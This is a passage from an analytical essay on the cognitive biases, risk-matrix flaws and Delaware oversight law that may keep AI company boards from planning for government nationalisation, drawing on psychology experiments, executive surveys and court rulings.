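Once an event is on the list, directors have to tell one small probability from another. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman asked people to judge how safe a chemical plant was. Some read that the chance of a fatal accident was 1 in 100,000, others 1 in a million and others 1 in 10 million. The three groups' ratings barely differed, although a fatal accident was a hundred times as likely in the first case as in the last. People could distinguish between the plants only when they had a lot of context, such as detailed comparisons with familiar accidents.

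The plant's risks were far smaller than the nationalisation risk a board would consider. Directors also see several risks side by side, while each person in this experiment saw a single number. Both differences should make the risk easier for a board to judge. Still, the result suggests that a bare "2%" on a list would mean little to directors unless they could compare it with other risks they already understood.

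People are also overconfident. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment in which participants picked the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time. When they gave odds of a million to 1 or more, they were right 90% of the time, which would have justified odds of 9 to 1. A director who puts the odds against a government takeover at a thousand to one may likewise be expressing a strong feeling rather than a measured probability.

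One remedy is to state the risk over a longer period. *Role of Heuristics and Biases in Decision-making for Low Probability Events* (Kunreuther and Meyer, 2020) suggests telling homeowners the chance of a severe hurricane over 25 years instead of one. It puts a yearly risk of 1 in 100 at "greater than 1-in-4" over that time. This is slightly too high, because 1 − 0.99^25 is 22%, but the longer period still makes the risk seem larger. For the imaginary AI company, a 2% risk over five years becomes about 10% over 25. That figure assumes that the risk stays constant, which is much less plausible for politics than for storms.

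Insurance experiments show how differently people respond to the same small risk. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (1993), McClelland, Schulze and Coursey had participants bid in auctions for insurance against losses of real money. When the loss was likely, most people bid near the expected loss. When its probability was 1%, some people bid nothing, others bid several times the expected loss, and hardly anyone bid close to the average.

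This split could matter a lot on a board, because directors vote. Suppose precautions against nationalisation are worth $400 million to the imaginary company. Four of its seven directors treat the risk as zero and want the company to spend nothing. The other three are very worried and want it to spend $2 billion. The average of the seven amounts is about $860 million, more than twice what the precautions are worth, but the majority would vote to spend nothing. Real directors would talk to each other first, and the worried ones might persuade the rest or settle for a smaller sum.

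Experiments have given conflicting results on whether people neglect losses because they are unlikely. In the 1970s, Slovic and several colleagues found that participants preferred to insure against likely small losses rather than unlikely large ones, even when the expected loss was the same. In *Insurance Decisions for Low-Probability Losses* (2009), Laury, McInnes and Swarthout corrected what they saw as flaws in the earlier designs, kept the expected loss and the relative price of insurance constant, and used real money. Their participants bought more insurance against the less likely losses. The researchers concluded that if people outside the laboratory buy too little insurance against disasters, the low probability is probably not the reason.

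Participants in the 2009 experiment knew the exact probability, loss and price, and they had to make a decision. Under those conditions, overweighting small probabilities would lead people to buy insurance, as Kahneman and Tversky found. A board considering nationalisation has none of that information, and nobody requires it to decide. The result is therefore good evidence against the simple claim that people ignore unlikely disasters, but it doesn't show whether they ignore disasters with no stated odds and no deadline for a decision.

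Kunreuther and Meyer group the reasons for poor preparation into six biases:

- **Myopia:** people look only a short way ahead when they weigh the cost of protection against its benefits.
- **Amnesia:** they forget the lessons of past disasters too quickly.
- **Optimism:** they underestimate the chance that a loss will happen to them.
- **Inertia:** they keep to the status quo when they are unsure whether a precaution is worthwhile.
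- **Simplification:** they consider only some of the relevant facts.
- **Herding:** they copy what others do.

Each of these biases is easy to imagine in an AI company. Directors might put off legal advice until after the next model's release, for example, or do nothing because no rival had done anything. A weakness of the list is that six biases can explain almost any failure to prepare after the event, including a reasonable decision that the precautions cost too much. Kunreuther and Meyer mean the list as a practical checklist, and their worked example is about flood insurance for homeowners. The list is mainly a summary of research on individuals rather than a test of how boards behave.

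### Plans that leave out interruptions

Boards spend much of their time approving plans, and most plans assume that the company will still control its own business when the plan ends. Research on the planning fallacy suggests why people find it hard to plan for any other outcome. The fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, even when people know that similar tasks have run late.

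In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their final-year theses. The students expected to take 34 days on average, and they took about 55. They were also asked when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Their average answer was 49 days, and more than half had not finished by their own worst-case date.

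In another of their experiments, students thought aloud while they predicted when they would finish a task. About three quarters of what they said concerned their plans for doing it, and very little concerned similar tasks in the past or problems that might come up. Asking students to remember past tasks did little by itself to reduce the bias, but the bias disappeared when they also had to describe how the present task could turn out the same way.

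Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues tested whether writing a pessimistic scenario changes people's predictions in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios While Predicting Task Completion Times* (2000). Participants wrote a pessimistic account of how their task might go, sometimes along with an optimistic one, but their predictions of how long it would take hardly changed. They were more willing to use a pessimistic scenario when predicting how long somebody else would take.

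So a board could commission a paper on nationalisation, discuss it and then approve the same strategy as before. Someone outside the company might take the paper more seriously. The experiment with past tasks suggests that directors would do better to ask how an earlier government takeover of a company began, and then work out how the same steps could happen at their own company.

These experiments are only partly comparable to a board's situation. The students predicted how long a task would take and largely caused their own delays, whereas a board has to estimate how likely an outside event is. The students also had a record of similar essays and projects to learn from. No AI company has been nationalised, so directors of AI companies would have to use past cases from banks, railways or oil companies and decide how similar they were.

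### What groups leave unsaid

In principle, a board should do better than its directors would alone. One director may have worked at the Defense Department and know how officials use emergency powers. Another may have heard a senator's staff discuss a draft law. If they put these facts together, the board could see a danger that no single director had noticed.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus tested whether groups combine the information their members hold separately. Groups of four students read about three candidates for student president and chose one after a discussion. Candidate A had the most good qualities. When every member read everything, 83% of the groups chose A. In other groups, the researchers divided A's good qualities among the members, so that each member saw only a few of them and A looked worse than a rival. Together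 the four students still had all the information, but only 18% of these groups chose A.

This arrangement is called a hidden profile because the best answer appears only when members combine what each of them knows. Although the students had no reason to hide anything, they mostly discussed what they had all read, and they tended to start with a favourite and defend it.

Stasser and Titus later explained part of the problem with a simple formula. If each person who knows a fact has a probability m of mentioning it, and n people know it, the probability that it comes up is:

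1 − (1 − m)^n

Suppose m, the chance that a director mentions a fact they know, is 0.3 on a board of seven. A fact that all seven directors know then has a 92% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one of them knows. The whole board is likely to know about revenue and the next product, but probably only one director knows about a conversation with an official, even if it matters far more.

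Many researchers have repeated the experiment. In *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012), Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups in total. Groups discussed far more of the information that everyone had than of the information that only one member had. The difference was two standard deviations, which is very large for a psychological effect. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts. Groups that brought up more of their unshared information made better decisions. Groups that met in person did no better than those that discussed the problem by computer.

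This is some of the most consistent evidence on group decisions, but researchers make the tasks difficult by dividing the facts so that each person begins with the wrong answer. A board's information might not be divided this way. Directors also know something about each other's backgrounds, while the students usually did not know who held which facts. Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum found in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion* (1995) that groups shared more when everyone knew which member was the expert on which subject. A chair could therefore ask the director with government experience to speak about government demands before the general discussion begins.

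The group in a hidden-profile experiment also has all the information it needs, but a board may lack some of it because a manager can leave an important fact out of the board papers.

### How far the results apply to directors

Most participants in these experiments were students, and many had little to lose. In the experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, a loss of 32 points was worth 64 cents. *The future of decisions from experience* (2023) notes that most research in this field uses a simplified task with two options and numerical feedback. Directors have lawyers, weeks to think and a company to protect, so they might be more careful.

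However, expertise and high stakes do not remove every error. The mechanics missed the absent branches, and the doctors gave probabilities that added up to far more than 100%. Slovic and colleagues also describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before the clay under it gave way. Each engineer gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges did. These professionals were making judgments in their own fields, which makes the evidence more relevant to company boards, though studies of executives are more relevant still.

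In a lottery experiment, the researcher sets the probability and can tell when someone gives a 10% risk too little weight. Nobody knows the true probability of a political event such as the US government nationalising OpenAI, so the experiments on description and experience cannot show that a particular board's estimate is too low.

The experiments on lists and descriptions avoid this problem because they show that people give inconsistent answers about the same event, and a researcher can detect inconsistency without knowing the right answer. A researcher could test directors in the same way, by asking half of a large group for the probability that their company loses control to the government within five years, and asking the other half for the probability of each route to that outcome. If the separate answers added up to much more than the single one, at least one set of estimates would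 be wrong. Nobody has published such a test with the directors of AI companies.

Unlike a lottery, a government also reacts to what a company does. If the company refuses an order or visibly prepares for a takeover, it might make one more likely.

In the button experiments, a student who wanted a better estimate could keep pressing, but directors cannot get more years of experience at will. The closest substitute is to study takeovers in other countries and industries, though directors would have to judge which of those cases resemble their own.

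## Studies of real boards and executives

Executives seem to think about risk differently from participants in lottery experiments. March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, drew on studies of how managers approach risk and concluded that managers were "quite insensitive" to estimates of how likely different outcomes were. Later researchers examined finance chiefs' forecasts, directors' silence in meetings and the prices boards pay for other companies. All of this work concerns people who were responsible for real companies, though none of it is about government takeovers.

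### How managers think about large, unlikely losses

In *Double Whammy* (2013), Budzier and Flyvbjerg summarise March and Shapira's findings that managers tended to ignore rare events and overestimate common ones, and paid more attention to the size of a possible loss than to its likelihood.

These two habits could have opposite effects on how a board treats nationalisation. Suppose the directors of the imaginary AI company ignore every event with a probability below 5% and rank the rest by the size of the loss. They would ignore the 2% risk of nationalisation and worry about the $2 billion contract. If they ignored only events below 1%, they would rank nationalisation first, because a loss of $400 billion is 200 times as large. Their estimate of the probability would be the same in both cases, and the only difference would be an informal cut-off that they may never have discussed.

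March and Shapira also found that managers distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling. Managers tend to believe that they can improve their odds, which a gambler has to accept. An AI executive might believe, for example, that good relations with officials would prevent a takeover. That could be partly true, but the company would still need a plan for an emergency.

In *Risk Taking*, Shapira reported a survey of 700 managers, which found that they imagined possible scenarios instead of estimating probabilities. Scenario methods may therefore suit executives better than a list of percentages, although a vivid scenario can make an event seem more likely than it is.

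People may not even ask for the odds. *High stakes decision making* describes a 1997 experiment by Huber, Wider and Huber in which only 22% of participants looked for probabilities when they assessed several risky management decisions. In another group, which received precise probabilities, fewer than 20% said the word "probability" as they talked through their choices, though some may have used the numbers without saying so.

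There is also evidence that managers take notice when a loss could destroy the company. Budzier and Flyvbjerg cite a 1980 study by Laughhunn and colleagues, in which 44% of managers switched to avoiding risk once a ruinous loss became possible. Some of the others were probably cautious already.

Meszaros (1999) studied six chemical companies in Philadelphia, whose managers recalled how the companies had reassessed their risks after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India. Meszaros concluded that a company first asked whether a rare event threatened its survival, then whether dealing with the risk appealed to senior management, and finally whether it could afford an adequate response.

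Nationalisation would easily count as a threat to an AI company's survival as an independent business. But senior managers might not want to prepare for a fight with a government that is also a customer and a regulator, so the company could know about the risk and still have no plan. The chemical companies also had a disaster at another company to prompt them, but no AI company has been nationalised yet.

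### Forecasts with ranges that are too narrow

The most detailed evidence on executives' calibration comes from chief financial officers. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) used quarterly surveys of US finance executives from June 2001 to March 2011. Each executive predicted the return on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, over the following year. They also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. If the executives were well calibrated, the actual return would fall between the two figures 80% of the time. It did so in 36% of the 13,346 forecasts.

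| | Return below the range | Return within the range | Return above the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect calibration | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| All quarters | 30.5% | 36.3% | 33.2% |
| Calm markets, June 2003 to November 2006 | 5.3% | 59.1% | 35.5% |
| Quarters when investors expected larger swings than usual | 40.8% | 23.0% | 36.2% |

The executives' ranges were too narrow, and returns fell both above and below them, so optimism alone cannot explain these results. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, but a range covering the middle 80% of yearly returns since 1950 would have been 42.2 points wide. Only 3.4% of the executives gave a range that wide. Bad outcomes to which they gave a 1-in-10 chance happened about three times as often as they expected, and four times as often in nervous markets.

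Ranges that are too narrow distort small probabilities most. The executives expected an average return of 5.8%, and their ranges implied a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 5.5 points. If returns followed a bell curve with those values, the chance of the market falling by 20% or more in a year would be about 1 in 700,000. With the historical standard deviation of 13.9 points, it would be about 3%. Nobody asked the executives about a 20% fall, and they would probably have given it a much higher probability than 1 in 700,000. But the example shows how underestimating the spread by a factor of two or three can lead someone to underestimate the chance of an extreme outcome by a factor of thousands.

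Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the narrow ranges. In one survey, Ben-David and colleagues asked executives how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million by doubling it every year. Just over half gave an answer between 19 and 21 (the correct answer is 20). Those who did badly on this question did not give narrower ranges than the others. Executives also improved little with repetition. If an executive's range implied smaller swings than option prices did, there was a 98% chance that the same would be true when they answered again at least a year later.

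Only 5% to 8% of the executives replied to a typical survey, and those who did may not have been representative. All the replies in a quarter also concerned the same market return, so the study contains only 40 overlapping tests rather than 13,346 independent ones. The 36% figure could therefore be off by several percentage points, but it is still far below 80%. A study by Inoue, Kato and Yamasaki, cited by Ben-David and colleagues, found that Japanese chief executives' ranges also contained the actual return 36% of the time.

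A board depends on finance chiefs for its budgets and plans. Ben-David and colleagues found that the executives who were most overconfident about the stock market were also overconfident about their own companies' projects. If the plan that reaches the board shows revenue between a slightly bad year and a slightly good one, the directors see nothing close to a government takeover. However, we can't infer from the study what probability a finance chief would give to a takeover, because it tested the ranges executives gave for stock market returns, and a takeover either happens or doesn't.

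Company projects have the same problem with extremes. Budzier and Flyvbjerg collected the budgets and final costs of 1,471 information technology projects worth $241 billion. The average project cost 27% more than planned, but they estimated that about 17% of projects overran by more than 48%, and these overran by 197% on average. They argue that decision-makers did not foresee these extremes. However, the data cover budgets and costs, not what decision-makers expected, and some managers may have deliberately set low budgets to get projects approved. Most of the projects also belonged to governments, and only 142 came from private organisations.

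### Why directors keep doubts to themselves

In the mid-1990s Mary Seawell was vice president of a small group in Denver that wanted to give drug users clean needles. The city council refused to legalise needle exchange, and one board member proposed doing it illegally. Seawell and the other seven members had doubts, but they sat through months of meetings about the plan without objecting. "I didn't think anyone else felt the same way I did," Seawell told the Stanford Social Innovation Review. When she spoke up, several others quickly agreed.

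Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Each person has private doubts, sees that nobody else is objecting, and concludes that the others have none. Unlike the students in the hidden-profile experiments, these people may all know the same facts and have the same worry.

For *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, Westphal and Bednar (2005) surveyed outside directors, meaning those who are not also managers, at more than 200 medium-sized US companies. When a company was performing badly, its outside directors tended to underestimate how many of their colleagues shared their concerns about its strategy. This made them less likely to raise those concerns, and the board was less likely to change course.

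Suppose that five of an AI company's seven directors privately think the company needs a plan for nationalisation, but each believes that only one other director would agree. None of them wants to take up time in a busy meeting with a subject they think most colleagues would find far-fetched, so the board never discusses it. The minutes would look the same as if no director had ever thought about nationalisation. The chair could tell the difference by asking each director privately how worried they are and how worried they think the others are.

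Westphal and Bednar found that pluralistic ignorance was weaker on boards whose outside directors had similar backgrounds or were friends. This is surprising, because directors' silence is often attributed to close-knit groups discouraging dissent. Benoît Monin, a psychologist at Stanford, told the Review that the result was "thought-provoking", and agreed with Westphal and Bednar that social ties can either encourage or discourage dissent. The finding suggests a problem for an AI company that wants to add a former defence official to its board. The newcomer may know much more about government than the other directors, but may also be less sure of what they think and slower to contradict them.

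Other surveys also suggest that directors find disagreement uncomfortable. The economist Nadya Malenko cites a 1989 survey by Lorsch and MacIver in which 49% of directors felt inhibited about taking a minority position, partly because they did not want to look uninformed. PwC's *2019 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* covered more than 700 directors of public companies. These directors were more dissatisfied with their fellow directors than in any earlier year of the survey. Yet PwC described boards as proud of their collegiality and unwilling to criticise members openly. Kakabadse and Kakabadse (2025), in *How silence shapes board decisions*, argue that speaking up depends on a board's culture rather than on the courage of individual directors.

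Silence may be more likely when the doubts concern the chief executive's own strategy. *Set up for a Fall* used surveys of US chief executives, other senior managers and directors from 2001 to 2007. Chief executives who received more flattery, and whose colleagues more often pretended to agree with them, were less likely to change a failing strategy. If an AI company's chief executive had publicly dismissed the idea of nationalisation, managers might hesitate to put it in the board papers.

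These studies rely mainly on what people said about themselves and their colleagues, and they show correlations rather than causes. A board might also keep a failing strategy because its directors saw nothing better. The results on silence and flattery come from companies that were doing badly, whereas Anthropic is one of the most valuable companies in the world, so its directors have much less reason to doubt its strategy. Success could make them more willing to raise a remote danger, or it could make the danger seem not worth mentioning.

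### When discussion makes a board more extreme

Groups that lean one way before a discussion often lean further that way afterwards. Psychologists call this group polarisation, and it means that discussion does not always correct a board's first impression. Zhu (2013), in *Group polarization on corporate boards*, tested this with acquisition premiums, the amounts that buyers pay for companies above their market price.

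Zhu used the premiums that directors had seen on earlier deals to predict what premium they would favour before meeting. When this prediction was relatively high, the board approved an even higher premium, and when it was relatively low, the board approved an even lower one. Suppose 30% is a typical premium and the directors' earlier deals averaged 40%. A board that followed its members' experience would pay about 40%, but a polarised board might pay 45%.

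In *Group Polarization in Board Decisions About CEO Compensation*, Zhu found a similar pattern in chief executives' pay. After discussion, outside directors who had seen high pay on other boards supported even higher pay, and those who had seen low pay supported even lower pay. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) have since used group polarisation to explain how boards of Chinese companies decide on changes of strategy.

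Zhu did not sit in on the meetings or ask directors for their opinions beforehand, so the difference between 40% and 45% could have another cause, such as a rival bidder who pushed up the price. Still, real boards made these decisions about large sums of money, and the same pattern appeared in two quite different kinds of decision.

If polarisation also affects how boards judge political risks, its direction would depend on the directors' experience. Most American directors have never seen a government take over a company they worked for, so they would probably start out sceptical that it could happen and become more so as they talked. If several directors had worked at banks during the 2008 rescues, discussion might instead lead the board to expect a takeover.

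### When managers and directors read a rating differently

Boards usually learn about risks from a summary, in which many companies colour each risk green, amber or red. Gulet Barre, a doctoral researcher at the Open University of the Netherlands, interviewed more than ten chief information security officers across Europe about how they use these colours to report cyber risks. Computer Weekly describes the results in *Dutch study uncovers cognitive biases undermining cyber security board decisions*.

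Most people know what to do about green and red, but amber is ambiguous. A security chief might use it for a risk that is under control and close to green, while a director reads it as almost red. Barre said the same scenario could even look red to a security chief and green to a director, or the other way round. He also described amber as a "parking space", because when a meeting is short, people are tempted to move a red risk down to amber and discuss it another time.

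Nationalisation could easily be rated amber. An AI company's general counsel might use amber to mean "unlikely, but we need to hire constitutional lawyers this year", while directors might take it to mean that managers are watching the situation and the board has nothing to decide. The company would then still have no constitutional lawyers, even though everyone had seen the risk. Barre is considering whether companies should explain what an amber rating means and what to do about it, as the leaflet that comes with a medicine does, or drop the rating altogether.

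One security chief told Barre that "bad news is good news", because directors find money for security as soon as a competitor suffers a serious attack. If AI boards behave the same way, they will start preparing for nationalisation only after the government takes over a rival. That might be too late, since the same law or emergency could affect several companies at once.

In *Fifty Shades of Orange*, Barre, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that such misreadings follow a pattern. They draw on construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about distant events than near ones. A security chief deals with attacks every day, while a director hears about them a few times a year. Nationalisation would probably feel even more distant to a director, although government-affairs staff might discuss it with officials every week.

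The study is useful mainly as an illustration. All the interviews were with security chiefs, so the account of what directors think is second-hand. The security chiefs may also be quick to blame the board, because their budgets depend on it. Barre was still running an experiment to test whether a different presentation would reduce the misreadings. In Barre's example, the director was more worried than the security chief, so the results don't show that boards always underestimate risks.

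### What leaders report about political risk

In 2025 the recruitment and consulting firm Korn Ferry surveyed 250 chief executives and directors of large organisations around the world. Of these, 63% said their company's risk had risen since 2024, while 3% said it had fallen. According to Korn Ferry's *Board Focus*, only 11% were "fully confident" in their ability to manage risk, and 7% were "extremely confident" that their organisation could handle geopolitical risk.

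These leaders don't seem complacent. If directors at AI companies would give similar answers, their main problem may be a lack of preparation rather than a failure to notice political danger. But the figures count only "extremely" confident answers, and a sensible person might never be more than fairly confident about geopolitical risk. Korn Ferry sells services to boards, so it benefits from finding that they need help. Its sample also mixes chief executives with directors, who may disagree about how well prepared a company is.

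Geopolitical risk is also a broad category. Someone answering in 2025 might have been thinking of tariffs, sanctions or a war over Taiwan rather than their own government taking over the company. A more useful survey would have separate questions about nationalisation, operational control, minority stakes and government orders. It would also cover what the company had done to prepare, because general confidence is hard to check.

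No published study appears to have observed or surveyed the board of an AI company, and these boards differ from those studied in ways that might matter. Nationalisation was in the news for much of 2026, so a director at OpenAI or Anthropic could mention it without seeming eccentric. Investors also have little power to remove these directors, which eases some of the pressure to focus on the next quarter's results. But an Anthropic director who owes their seat to the founders may find it harder to tell them that their plans don't account for a government takeover.

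## Incentives, law and scoring methods that keep the scenario off the agenda

Directors who judged probabilities well and spoke freely could still leave nationalisation off the agenda. The grid that many companies use to rank risks can put it near the bottom, and directors are unlikely to lose a lawsuit for ignoring it. They might also decide that a board can do nothing about a government takeover.

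### How a risk matrix ranks a takeover

A risk matrix is a grid on which managers score each risk for likelihood and impact, often from 1 to 5. They multiply the two scores to get a priority. Managers at an AI company worth $100 billion might see a 5% chance that the government will nationalise it in the coming year, which would cost shareholders $70 billion, and a 60% chance that a new data centre will open late, which would cost $2 billion.

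| Risk | Likelihood score | Impact score | Priority | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalisation | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5% × $70 billion = $3.5 billion |
| Data-centre delay | 4 | 2 | 8 | 60% × $2 billion = $1.2 billion |

The delay gets the higher priority, although the expected loss from a takeover is almost three times as large. The scores only rank losses and likelihoods, but managers multiply them as if they were amounts. A loss of $70 billion is 35 times as big as one of $2 billion, but its score of 5 is only two and a half times the smaller loss's score of 2. The likelihood scores also understate the difference, though by less, since 60% is twelve times 5% and its score of 4 is four times the score of 1.

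The result depends on the 5% figure. That is roughly what Manifold's traders implied for OpenAI, but it is higher than most of the other evidence supports for a single company. If the chance of a takeover were below about 1.7% a year, the delay really would be the larger expected loss. But the scores would not change, because risks of 5% and 0.5% would both get a 1 for likelihood.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics of these grids and found that the problem is general. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. Matrices do worst when the frequent risks are mild and the severe ones are rare, and relying on one can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. For example, a takeover scored 1 × 5 ties with a minor risk scored 5 × 1, such as an almost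 certain loss of $50 million, though the takeover's expected loss is about 70 times as large. On a well-run company's list of risks, the frequent ones are probably mild and the severe ones rare, because managers will already have dealt with most problems that were both frequent and severe.

Cox also found that two people can give the same risk opposite ratings, because they have to judge for themselves how severe an uncertain consequence would be. A finance chief who expects the government to pay full price for the shares might score the impact of nationalisation as 1, while a general counsel concerned about the company's independence might score it as 5.

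Talbot (2018) defends risk matrices, arguing that they promote discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating, and focus decision-makers on the highest priorities. But a busy board with that focus may never discuss a tail scenario that falls below the cut-off. *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, which reports two online experiments with 2,699 people, found that a matrix was not always better than plain text. People understood a matrix better when its labels showed that the steps between levels were unequal. Labelling the impact levels $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion would at least show directors how much larger each level is than the one before.

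*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing scores with numerical ranges and probability distributions. The numbers for nationalisation would be partly guesswork, but directors could see the guesses and challenge them.

Ranking risks by expected loss can understate those a company might not survive. *ERM at the Speed of Thought* (Levine, 2016), a paper on how companies assess their risks, describes a free game with an 80% chance of winning $1 billion and a 20% chance of losing $1 million. The average result is a gain of almost $800 million, yet most people could not afford the possible loss. A company that could not continue in its present form after nationalisation has a similar reason to give that risk more weight than its expected loss implies.

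Unlikely risks also add up. If a company faces 20 independent risks, each with a 1% chance of happening in a year, the chance that at least one of them happens is:

1 − (1 − 0.01)^20 ≈ 18%

Levine calculates that the chance of at least one of the 20 events happening rises to about 86% over ten years. A board that dismissed each event for its low score would therefore probably dismiss one that later happens.

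Arithmetic can show the flaws in the matrix, but their effect on AI companies is a guess because outsiders don't know whether these companies' boards use a matrix or where nationalisation would appear on it.

### What Delaware law requires of directors

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs their directors' duties. One of these, the duty of oversight, requires directors to make an honest effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them, and then to monitor it. The modern form of the duty comes from a 1996 case in which shareholders of Caremark, a health-care company, said the directors should have known that employees were breaking a federal law on payments for referrals.

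The judge, William Allen, distinguished a bad decision from a failure to consider a problem. Directors who make a bad decision are not liable if they used a rational process or acted in good faith, even if a judge thinks the decision was "stupid" or "egregious". Directors who fail to act are liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight. Will (2026), a judge on the Delaware Court of Chancery, similarly wrote that directors' separate duty of care is "not about results; it is about process."

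Citigroup's shareholders tried to extend the duty of oversight to business risk after the bank lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages. They argued that its directors had ignored falling house prices, rising foreclosures and the bankruptcies of several lenders. In 2009 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed these oversight claims. It called monitoring business risk "fundamentally different" from monitoring fraud and crime, and held that directors are not personally liable for "failure to predict the future". A board committee responsible for risk had met 11 times in 2006 and 12 times in 2007, so the shareholders could not say that the bank had no system for overseeing risk.

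The court reasoned that after a huge loss, a judge can hardly tell whether the directors misjudged the risk or judged it correctly and were unlucky. This reasoning applies especially well to tail scenarios. Gentile and Christensen (2009) noted that the ruling was the first to acknowledge a duty to oversee business risk, but that it made a claim for breach of that duty extraordinarily difficult to win.

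Directors who have no system for monitoring serious risks may have to defend a lawsuit, as Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) showed. The case concerned Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company whose ice cream caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received test reports of listeria in its plants, but the minutes showed "no board-level discussion" of them, according to Skadden (2019). The Delaware Supreme Court let the lawsuit against the directors continue because a board must at least try to monitor such dangers. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) describes the case as a warning about "mission critical" issues, which for an ice-cream maker include food safety.

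Later rulings have mostly kept legal compliance separate from business risk. In September 2025 the Court of Chancery let most of a case over drug-safety compliance at the pharmaceutical company Teligent go ahead (Bonadurer, *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*). In January 2026 it allowed a claim over sexual misconduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026).

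Two months later, the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against directors of B. Riley, a financial company that had lost heavily on a risky investment. The alleged warnings included a partner company's falling forecasts and debt downgrades, which the court called "quintessential business risks". The court also rejected the argument that directors should have known more, because they can be liable for ignoring a warning only if they actually knew about it.

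In August the court dismissed claims against Boeing's directors over the door panel that blew out of an aircraft in 2024. Aircraft safety is clearly mission critical for Boeing, but the board had received detailed reports on it and managers had responded to problems. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) notes that judges have dismissed claims against several boards since 2023 and allowed some others to proceed. The first full trial of an oversight claim, against Blue Bell's directors, ended in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) expected the directors to win.

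None of these cases concerned a government takeover. But a lawful nationalisation involves no wrongdoing by the company, so a judge would probably treat it as a business risk. By contrast, a company that defied an export rule or an order under the Defense Production Act could be breaking the law. A company lawyer deciding what the board must hear about would therefore have good reason to include these rules and orders, but much less reason to include nationalisation.

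A direct threat might change this. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, write that directors could be liable if they consciously ignored "clear warnings that the corporation was headed for serious corporate trauma". They represent Boeing and its directors, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the risk of liability. A letter from the Defense Secretary threatening to take over the company might count as such a warning. A newspaper article about nationalisation probably wouldn't, since the warnings in the Citigroup case were also mostly public.

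OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, and the first Delaware ruling on the duties of such companies' directors came in July 2026. The company in the case needed money, and its board agreed to a deal that could raise two investors' combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Directors of an ordinary company must seek the best price when they sell control. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) explains that the court did not apply that rule to these directors. Instead, they had to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct.

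Anthropic's board could therefore probably turn down a generous government offer for a controlling stake, or accept a lower one that came with safety guarantees. The law protects such a decision if the directors are informed and have no personal interest in it. This gives them some reason to study the subject before an offer arrives, but it doesn't oblige them to.

### Whether written records are dangerous

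Directors might also avoid the subject because they fear that a written discussion will appear in a lawsuit. This fear has some basis, since Delaware law lets shareholders request a company's internal records, and the B. Riley lawsuit drew on records obtained this way. In the Boeing case, the judge ruled that shareholders had to draft their complaint using only such records, according to Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (2025).

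In oversight cases, though, records seem to help directors more than they hurt them. The case against Blue Bell's board went ahead because of a gap in the minutes. Boeing's extensive files helped to end the case against its board. Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2019) concluded from the Blue Bell ruling that boards should document their discussions of legal compliance, financial performance and whether the company can keep operating.

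The worry makes more sense for a dispute with the government. If a board paper warned that half the research staff would resign after a takeover, government lawyers might use it to argue that the company was worth less than its owners claimed. Officials who learned which terms the board would accept could start their bargaining there. Preparation might also make a company look as if it expected to lose, or it might deter officials by showing that the company was ready to fight. This reasoning is plausible but not based on evidence from real boards. A company could reduce the danger by having lawyers lead the discussion and keeping its negotiating position out of the minutes.

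### Who would lose from a takeover

Directors have little of their own money at stake. The charters of Citigroup and B. Riley protected directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith or disloyalty. Insurers have also paid to settle oversight claims at many companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026). A director who neglected the risk of nationalisation might end their career in embarrassment, but probably wouldn't have to pay anything personally.

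The argument that executives and shareholders have little incentive to prepare for political risk is based on reasoning about their interests rather than on studies of how they treat such risk. If an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, an executive who expects to leave in four years has an 81% chance of leaving before it happens. The cost of preparing comes out of this year's budget, while the benefit may go to a successor. This incentive should be weaker for a founder who owns a large share of the company and expects to stay.

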